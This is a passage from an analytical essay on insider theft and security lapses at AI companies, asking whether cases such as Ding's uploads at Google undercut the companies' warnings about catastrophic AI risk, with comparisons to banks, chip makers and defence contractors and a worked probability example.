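Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has been the most direct about the threat. At the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, in March 2025, he said that some of the industry's secrets were a few lines of code worth $100 million. He said he was sure that people were trying to steal them and that "they may be succeeding". He didn't identify any spies or cases. He was also arguing that the US government should help companies defend themselves, so he had a reason to present the threat as serious.

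His company's main security standard isn't well suited to his example. Bandwidth limits and rules about where to store weights don't protect a secret that an employee can quickly memorise. Anthropic's plans to separate teams and restrict knowledge of training techniques are more relevant, but it has published much less about how it carries them out.

Others have talked mainly about protecting model weights and stopping hackers. In 2023 Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief, told VentureBeat that he spent almost half his time thinking about protecting the one file that contains the model's weights. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called in a July 2024 newspaper article for better defences against hackers who might steal weights and training data. He did not dwell on employees, perhaps because voicing suspicion of staff in public makes it harder to recruit and keep them. Many of the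 best AI researchers in the United States come from China, and vague warnings about spies could make all of them feel like suspects.

### What have companies tightened since 2025?

The fullest account of OpenAI's security overhaul is a July 2025 Financial Times report, which cited people close to the company. OpenAI had begun "information tenting", under which only staff admitted to a project could discuss it, even in a shared office. It kept some technology on computers isolated from other networks, used fingerprint checks for some rooms, and blocked unapproved outgoing internet connections. It had also tightened physical security at its data centres.

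According to the newspaper, OpenAI sped up these changes after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competitive model in January 2025. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training on ChatGPT's answers, which doesn't require an insider, so fear of disloyal staff was probably not its only motive.

The Financial Times reported in June 2024 that Google, OpenAI and other technology companies were screening employees and applicants more closely because of concerns about Chinese espionage. Vetting can uncover a false identity or an undisclosed employer, but it would have been less useful against Ding when Google hired him in 2019. He had nothing to hide yet, since his first known upload and the job offer from Rongshu came three years later. Google would have had to check him again, and his long stay in China in the winter of 2022 might have been a good occasion.

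Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says that a company-wide effort since early April had reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. The company had also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. For this work, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work.

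The main reasons Anthropic gave were the growing power of its Mythos model, which made it a target for well-funded attackers, and the number of AI agents working inside the company, not fear of its own staff. Still, a rule that blocks unapproved traffic works the same way whether a hacker, an agent or an engineer is trying to send the file.

Anthropic has also begun to share less with its employees. Until July 2026, everyone with regular clearance was entitled to see its risk reports in full. It now promises the full version to at least 200 employees, while the others see one with a few passages removed. It said some of the information was sensitive enough to need "greater internal compartmentalization", especially as the company grew. The drawback is that fewer employees may know about security weaknesses and press the company to fix them.

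All of these accounts come from the companies or from people close to them. No outsider has published a test of whether an employee at any of the four companies could still steal source code.

### Which promises would have applied to the known cases?

The next table includes a case at Anthropic that did not lead to a public lawsuit. Anthropic pays data-labelling companies to help train and test its models. In spring 2026 a few contractors at these companies exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, a code that lets a program use a model. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable. They did not take any model weights. An outsider tipped off Anthropic in April, and it shut off the access within 90 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters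 off*.

Only Ding's case has led to a conviction. Anthropic has confirmed the contractors' access, and the other entries are allegations. The sixth column gives the closest control a developer had publicly promised or the press had reported.

| Case | Access | Channel | What raised the alarm | Time to discovery | Closest control | Before or after the theft? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google, main uploads 2022–23 | Data-centre documents | PDFs to a personal cloud account | Outside tip | 587 days | Monitoring of access to valuable secrets (Anthropic, October 2024) | After, and by another company |
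| Samaneh Ghandali, Google, 2023 | Phone-chip files | Messaging platform | Google's security systems | Not public | The same | After, and by another company |
| Li, xAI, July 2025 | All of xAI's technology | Personal cloud account | Log review | 17 days | Security against motivated non-state thieves (xAI, February 2025) | Before, as a plan |
| Employee who returned to Apple, OpenAI, June 2026 | Plans for an unreleased device | Personal accounts | Internal review | At most 134 days | Blocking of unapproved outgoing connections (reported July 2025) | Before |
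| Alfozan, OpenAI, September 2026 | The building, but not the room | Hidden recorder | Security sweep | About 2 days | Sweeps for listening devices (Anthropic, October 2024) | Before, but by another company |
| Vendors' contractors, Anthropic, 2026 | A vendor's data platform | API key | Outside tip | Several weeks | Permissions limited by role (Anthropic, October 2024) | Before |

Google did not break these promises in 2022 because no company had made them yet. But it already had rules with the same purpose, so the later promises are less new than they appear. Anthropic plans to monitor access to valuable secrets, which Google was already trying to do when it failed to detect Ding.

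Three cases are more awkward for the companies because they happened after the company had promised controls. In each, the control may well have worked where the company had installed it, but the insider took another route. xAI's promise may have been meant to cover only model weights. OpenAI's block on outgoing connections may protect the computers that hold its models but not the laptops of people designing a consumer device. Anthropic's rules for its own employees may not have applied to the vendor's platform through which the contractors got in.

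The known discovery times after Ding's are all shorter, but this is weak evidence of a trend. The cases involve different companies and different kinds of theft, and the table can't include anyone who copied files in 2026 and hasn't yet been detected.

AI that searches all of a company's records would probably have been the most useful of the controls now on offer against Ding. Google's software checked files individually and missed his PDFs because they lacked the usual identifiers. A system that combined each employee's records could have connected his bulk uploads to a private account, his long absence in China and, later, the use of his badge to open doors in California while he was logged in from Asia. None of these facts proves theft, but few employees' records would have shown all of them. However, Anthropic has promised such a system only for critical AI development work, which might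 not cover an engineer reading chip specifications on an intranet.

No company has promised a control that would stop an employee from photographing a screen or remembering a training recipe. The best a company can do is limit how many people learn the recipe, as OpenAI's tents and Anthropic's clearance levels are meant to do. But researchers who cannot discuss each other's work will make fewer discoveries, which is presumably why both companies leave much of their research open to most of the staff.

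## Do these cases show that the companies doubt their own warnings?

These cases are only weak evidence that the companies doubt their own warnings. Leaders of AI companies warn that their technology could cause a catastrophe, yet employees have taken chip designs and, allegedly, source code. However, a company that fully believed the warnings could easily have lost the same files, and other employers have lost secrets that they certainly thought dangerous.

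One of the strongest warnings came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team. In September 2026 he said that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

### The argument and who has made it

The suspicion can be set out in three steps:

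1. A company that believed its technology could cause a catastrophe would guard that technology closely.
2. The cases show ordinary staff removing secrets, in Ding's case for almost a year before anyone noticed.
3. So the companies do not fully believe their own warnings.

Nobody prominent seems to have published exactly this argument. The investor Marc Andreessen came closest in March 2024, three days before prosecutors unsealed the charges against Ding. *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* (Confino, 2024) reports that he asked readers to suppose that AI was like atomic technology in 1943. He said OpenAI would then need strict vetting, constant surveillance and armed guards, but American AI labs had "the security equivalent of swiss cheese", and a spy could bribe the cleaners to plug devices into laptops. He then called every part of this absurd, because AI "isn't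 nukes, it's math".

In another article, Fortune (2024) took the first post at face value and described Andreessen as worried. The follow-up post makes it more likely that he was mocking the comparison with the bomb. Even if he was, he did not accuse the labs of lying about what they believed.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, saw the same mismatch but drew the opposite conclusion. He assumes the labs believe they are building the most powerful weapon America has ever had, and thinks they are failing to act on that belief. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he cites Ding's arrest as "probably just the tip of the iceberg" and complains that the labs measure their security against "random tech startups".

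Most people who doubt the warnings question the companies' motives rather than their security. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that talk of extinction also advertises how powerful the product is. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had anything to sell. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, took part in a long debate on the subject in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. This is good evidence that the idea did not start as marketing, but weaker evidence about whether a company with thousands of employees and investors to please still acts on it.

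### Would a sincere company guard everything closely?

Several people who take the danger seriously agree that a company should protect its technology. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) advises labs to secure their model weights before developing more powerful models. According to Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026), David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit in 2026 and wrote that AI labs should run like nuclear plants.

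But the first step needs more support than this, because it is a prediction about what a company that believed its warnings would do with competitors a few months behind it.

Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, explains in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* why such a company might hold back on security. He thinks the most capable weights are well worth protecting, but restricting who can open a file also reduces the number of people who can help with the problem, and staff complain even about using a company phone. A company could not keep up precautions that halved the speed of its research or annoyed its researchers so much that they joined a competitor. Some of the usual methods of secret government projects would not work at all, since many of the best researchers are not citizens and could not get security clearances.

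The strongest protections also take years to build. AI Lab Watch, which follows the companies' safety plans, estimates that a company would need at least a couple of years to prepare for the most capable state attackers. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates about five years and says most labs are two or three levels short on RAND's scale. A company that started serious work in 2023 could therefore still be vulnerable.

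Competition also discourages strict security. If it slowed every lab by 10 percent, Situational Awareness argues, the result would be a tragedy of the commons, because the country would be better off if every lab accepted the delay, but a lab that accepted it alone would fall behind. AI Lab Watch suggests that a sincere company should at least say publicly what security it would adopt if its competitors did the same. Anthropic has done roughly that by recommending an industry standard that it does not promise to meet alone. This is some evidence of sincerity, though it demands much less of the company than meeting the standard would.

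The competition argument has a stronger version. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, Goedecke responds to the claim that anyone who believed AI was that dangerous would be attacking data centres instead of working at a lab. Goedecke answers that many researchers think the first group to build superintelligent AI will be able to stop everyone else, so they feel obliged to get there before someone careless does. Someone who believes this will want to move fast and may treat security checks as a nuisance.

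But the same belief gives a company a strong reason to worry about theft. If being first matters so much, losing its methods to a competitor would be a disaster, and the time saved by skipping security would do little to make up for it. A company could still reasonably accept the risk, because security measures would certainly cause a small delay and a damaging theft might never happen. That decision would be harder to defend after several thefts had come to light.

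The kind of catastrophe the company fears also matters. Hubinger was talking about AI that kills everyone, which could happen without any theft. Someone who mainly worries that a model will escape human control might spend the security budget on monitoring the model. Theft would still matter to them, because losing a lead to theft leaves less time for safety work, but a leaked drawing of a network card would not be their first concern.

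Jordan, in *Peter Jordan's quick takes*, goes further and suggests that better security at AI labs could make things worse. If anyone could easily steal any model, training one would be unprofitable, and companies would invest less in dangerous AI. Jordan sets misuse aside and accepts that the case for security is much stronger for people who worry about misuse. The companies do worry about it, so they cannot use this argument to excuse weak security.

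Cost is also a poor excuse for some of the failures in these cases. Searching Ding's upload history when Google interviewed him, or Li's when he resigned, would have been cheap, and any company worried about theft, even if only to protect its profits, should have done it. Google's failure to stop Ding therefore looks more like a mistake than a sign of what it believed about extinction.

### Were the stolen files the dangerous part?

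The first step of the argument is most convincing for model weights, but no employee is known to have taken any. A small group could not have done anything catastrophic with the documents Ding took, which were about chips and data centres.

This objection is weaker in the xAI case, because training code and methods can help a competitor build a dangerous model of its own. Aschenbrenner thinks methods are arguably more important to protect than today's weights, since a lab may already be working out the ideas behind a far more powerful system. He thinks only dozens of people need the key details of any one breakthrough, so a company could vet and closely monitor them. Brundage suspects that protecting a large share of the methods would cost too much, because they are easy to remember and pass on. He would focus on protecting weights instead.

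Both men worked at OpenAI and take the danger seriously. If they disagree about whether a responsible company should try to keep its methods secret, the loss of some methods cannot show that the company was insincere.

Open sharing inside a company can also be a deliberate choice. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story based partly on five people familiar with the company's practices. This makes it easier for engineers to reuse one another's work, but it also makes that work easier for a thief to exploit. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred attackers, but AI agents can now search it for them. OpenAI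 says that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one does not contain weights. If so, it has protected its most dangerous files better than the rest, as a company that believed its own warnings would.

A company that cared only about money would do the same, however, because weights are expensive as well as dangerous.

### Whose warnings, and since when?

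A company does not have beliefs the way a person does, and Google's leaders talk about AI risk differently. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has compared AI to nuclear energy and said it could be "terribly destructive". Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "the biggest risk could be missing out". Both quotations appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025). Ding's case is poor evidence about what Hassabis believes, because the parent company's security team handled it. It may be slightly better evidence about Pichai's priorities, but Pichai was not the one giving the warning.

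The timing also partly excuses Google. Ding's main series of uploads ended on 2 May 2023, four weeks before Hassabis, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman signed a one-sentence public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Google's 2022 controls came before most of the loud warnings from company leaders, though not before people like Amodei held those beliefs. The timing does not excuse Google's failure in December 2023 or xAI's in July 2025.

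Elon Musk, xAI's founder, had been warning about AI for years by then. When Andreessen complained about the labs' security in March 2024, Musk replied that it "would certainly be easy for a state actor" to steal OpenAI's secrets, Confino reports. Sixteen months later, according to xAI, its engineer Li uploaded its code to a personal account.

At OpenAI, the disagreement seems to be between staff and management. AsiaOne reports that employees raised security concerns with top executives and the board even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and that some concluded management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story, reports that two employees later emailed executives to say the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives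 replied that the tests had to move forward as quickly as possible. That dispute concerned monitoring models rather than staff, but it involved the same trade-off between security and speed.

These reports are better evidence for the argument than the thefts are. Any company can fail to notice an upload, but it is harder to explain why leaders who feared a catastrophe would do little after years of specific warnings from their own people. OpenAI denies that it neglected the problem, and a spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. In August 2026 a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. That is a large commitment, although OpenAI was also planning to sell shares to the public and had commercial reasons to look secure.

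Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, offers a simpler explanation than disbelief. He wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense. People often take risks they believe are real, as do plenty of smokers who know that smoking may kill them. An executive who thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and builds it anyway, has already accepted a far larger risk than that of a dishonest engineer. Accepting weak security as well may be reckless, but it does not prove that the executive secretly thinks AI poses no risk.

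### The thefts nobody hears about

The second step of the argument relies on public cases, which are an unrepresentative sample. A theft becomes a public case only if somebody notices it, the company decides not to settle quietly, and lawyers or prosecutors think they can win.

Without the tip about his talk in Beijing, Ding would probably have flown back to China unnoticed, and his would not be the best-known case of AI theft. Other engineers may have stolen secrets and escaped notice because they gave no public talk. Brundage makes a similar point about hacking: a company might suffer a breach that the public never learns of, and lose neither money nor reputation.

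A company's decision to sue depends on many things besides the theft. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* describe trade-secret suits as a powerful tool against competitors and former employees, so a list of lawsuits partly reflects which companies wanted to fight each other in court.

Successful controls are even harder to see. If Google's software blocks an upload and the matter ends there, there is no indictment or news story. Google could have stopped a hundred people like Ding, or none, and the public record would look the same. So the cases cannot show how often employees steal, how often controls work, or how the companies compare. Anthropic has not publicly accused an employee of theft, which could mean that its controls are excellent, its staff are loyal, or it has missed a theft.

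Some observers believe that theft goes well beyond the known cases. Andreessen said he assumed that China was getting nightly downloads of all American AI research. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes all the leading American labs as "almost certainly" penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party. They could be right, but neither has published evidence that an outsider could check. Jeremie Harris, chief executive of Gladstone AI, made a more modest claim in The Washington Times (2024). His firm advises US agencies and had spoken to insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other developers. He said the security practices there would really concern a professional who saw them, but the firm would not say which lab had which problem. If security is weak across the whole industry, including at companies that don't warn loudly about AI, then weak security is a poor test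 of whether a company believes the warnings.

### Do banks, chip makers and defence contractors do better?

Nobody can compare theft rates, because the selection problem affects every industry. Comparing individual cases still shows what can happen to employers with strong reasons to be careful.

Banks and trading firms have guarded valuable code for decades. On his last day at Goldman Sachs in June 2009, the programmer Sergey Aleynikov uploaded more than 500,000 lines of its high-speed trading code to a server in Germany and deleted the history of his commands. xAI's account of Li is strikingly similar. The FBI arrested Aleynikov four weeks later. (A jury convicted him, but an appeals court ruled in 2012 that the federal laws of the time did not cover what he had done.)

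Situational Awareness cites trading firms such as Jane Street to show that a private company can keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. But in April 2024 Jane Street sued two former traders and their new employer, the hedge fund Millennium, alleging that they had taken a highly profitable trading strategy. The parties settled that December. Trading firms may still keep secrets better than AI labs do, but they have the same trouble protecting ideas that departing employees remember.

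The chip industry has had thefts too. In 2025 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, said its routine monitoring had found unauthorised activity. Taiwanese prosecutors charged a former TSMC engineer and two colleagues who still worked there at the time over secrets of its newest manufacturing process. Unlike Google, which failed to detect Ding's main uploads, TSMC caught the activity itself.

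Defence contractors have the strictest rules, including background checks and security clearances, but also some of the worst losses. In 2006 the FBI searched the house of Greg Chung, an engineer at Boeing and formerly at Rockwell, and found more than 250,000 pages of company documents, about 18 times as many as Ding uploaded. Chung had been in contact with Chinese officials since the late 1970s, and the FBI identified him through another spy case. Soviet spies also got into Los Alamos, where scientists were building the atomic bomb, although nobody doubted what the bomb could do.

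Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme collected insider cases from many industries. Its researchers found that people who steal intellectual property usually have permission to access it and often take it within about a month of resigning. Li fits this pattern almost exactly. The researchers relied mainly on cases that came to light, so their findings describe thieves who get caught.

Some things do seem to stay safe. Brundage points out that nobody has stolen a nuclear weapon and used it on a city, and that companies routinely protect the master keys behind secure websites, even though those keys could be worth billions of dollars to a thief. There are few of these weapons and keys, and hardly anyone has to handle them. Model weights could be protected similarly. A company's designs and code are more like Boeing's drawings, which thousands of engineers needed for their work.

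AI companies are probably worse than banks at limiting what staff can read and copy, given how widely Google and OpenAI shared internal material. They are also unlikely to match defence contractors, whose government customers impose security rules. But thefts like Ding's and Li's happen in all these industries, so a few at AI companies do not need a special explanation.

### How much should the cases change anyone's mind?

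An invented example shows what the argument depends on. Suppose someone starts with even odds on whether an AI company sincerely believes its warnings, then learns that an insider has walked out with its secrets. Imagine 200 such companies, 100 sincere and 100 insincere. If such a lapse is 60 percent likely at a sincere company and 80 percent likely at an insincere one, there will be 60 lapses in the first group and 80 in the second. The chance that a company with a lapse is sincere is

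60 ÷ (60 + 80) = 43 percent.

That is a small drop from 50. But if sincere companies were so careful that only 10 percent of them had a lapse, the answer would be

10 ÷ (10 + 80) = 11 percent.

The news is the same in both calculations, and so is the behaviour of the insincere companies. Only the assumption about sincere companies has changed:

| Chance of a lapse at a sincere company | Chance at an insincere company | Belief that the company is sincere, after a lapse |
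|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 11% |
| 40% | 80% | 33% |
| 60% | 80% | 43% |
| 80% | 80% | 50% |

Anyone who assumes that the first step of the argument holds almost without exception is using the top row. For designs and code, the bottom two rows seem closer to the truth, because Boeing, Goldman Sachs and Los Alamos had excellent reasons to be careful and lost their secrets anyway.

The result also depends on the starting point. A reader persuaded by Alexander might start at 80 percent instead of 50. With the 60 and 80 percent figures, a lapse would lower that only to 75 percent.

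Repeating the calculation for every case in the news would also be a mistake, because Ding's uploads are evidence about Google and Li's alleged upload is evidence about xAI. Adding them together would make sense only if all the companies shared one set of beliefs.

The selection problem can even reverse the result. The example so far assumes that every lapse becomes public. Suppose instead that sincere companies look harder for thieves, so that half of their lapses become public, compared with a quarter at insincere companies. Then 30 sincere companies and 20 insincere ones have public cases, and a public case raises the chance that a company is sincere from 50 to 60 percent. These figures are also invented, and a company that hides its lapses could push them the other way. Without knowing how many thefts go unnoticed, nobody can be sure whether a public case should make them more or less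 confident that a company is sincere.

A theft of model weights would be stronger evidence that a company doubts its own warnings. If an employee at a company that warns about extinction could copy its newest model onto a memory card and leave with it, the top row of the table would be a fairer guide, because few people need access to those files and the company has said they are what it most needs to protect.
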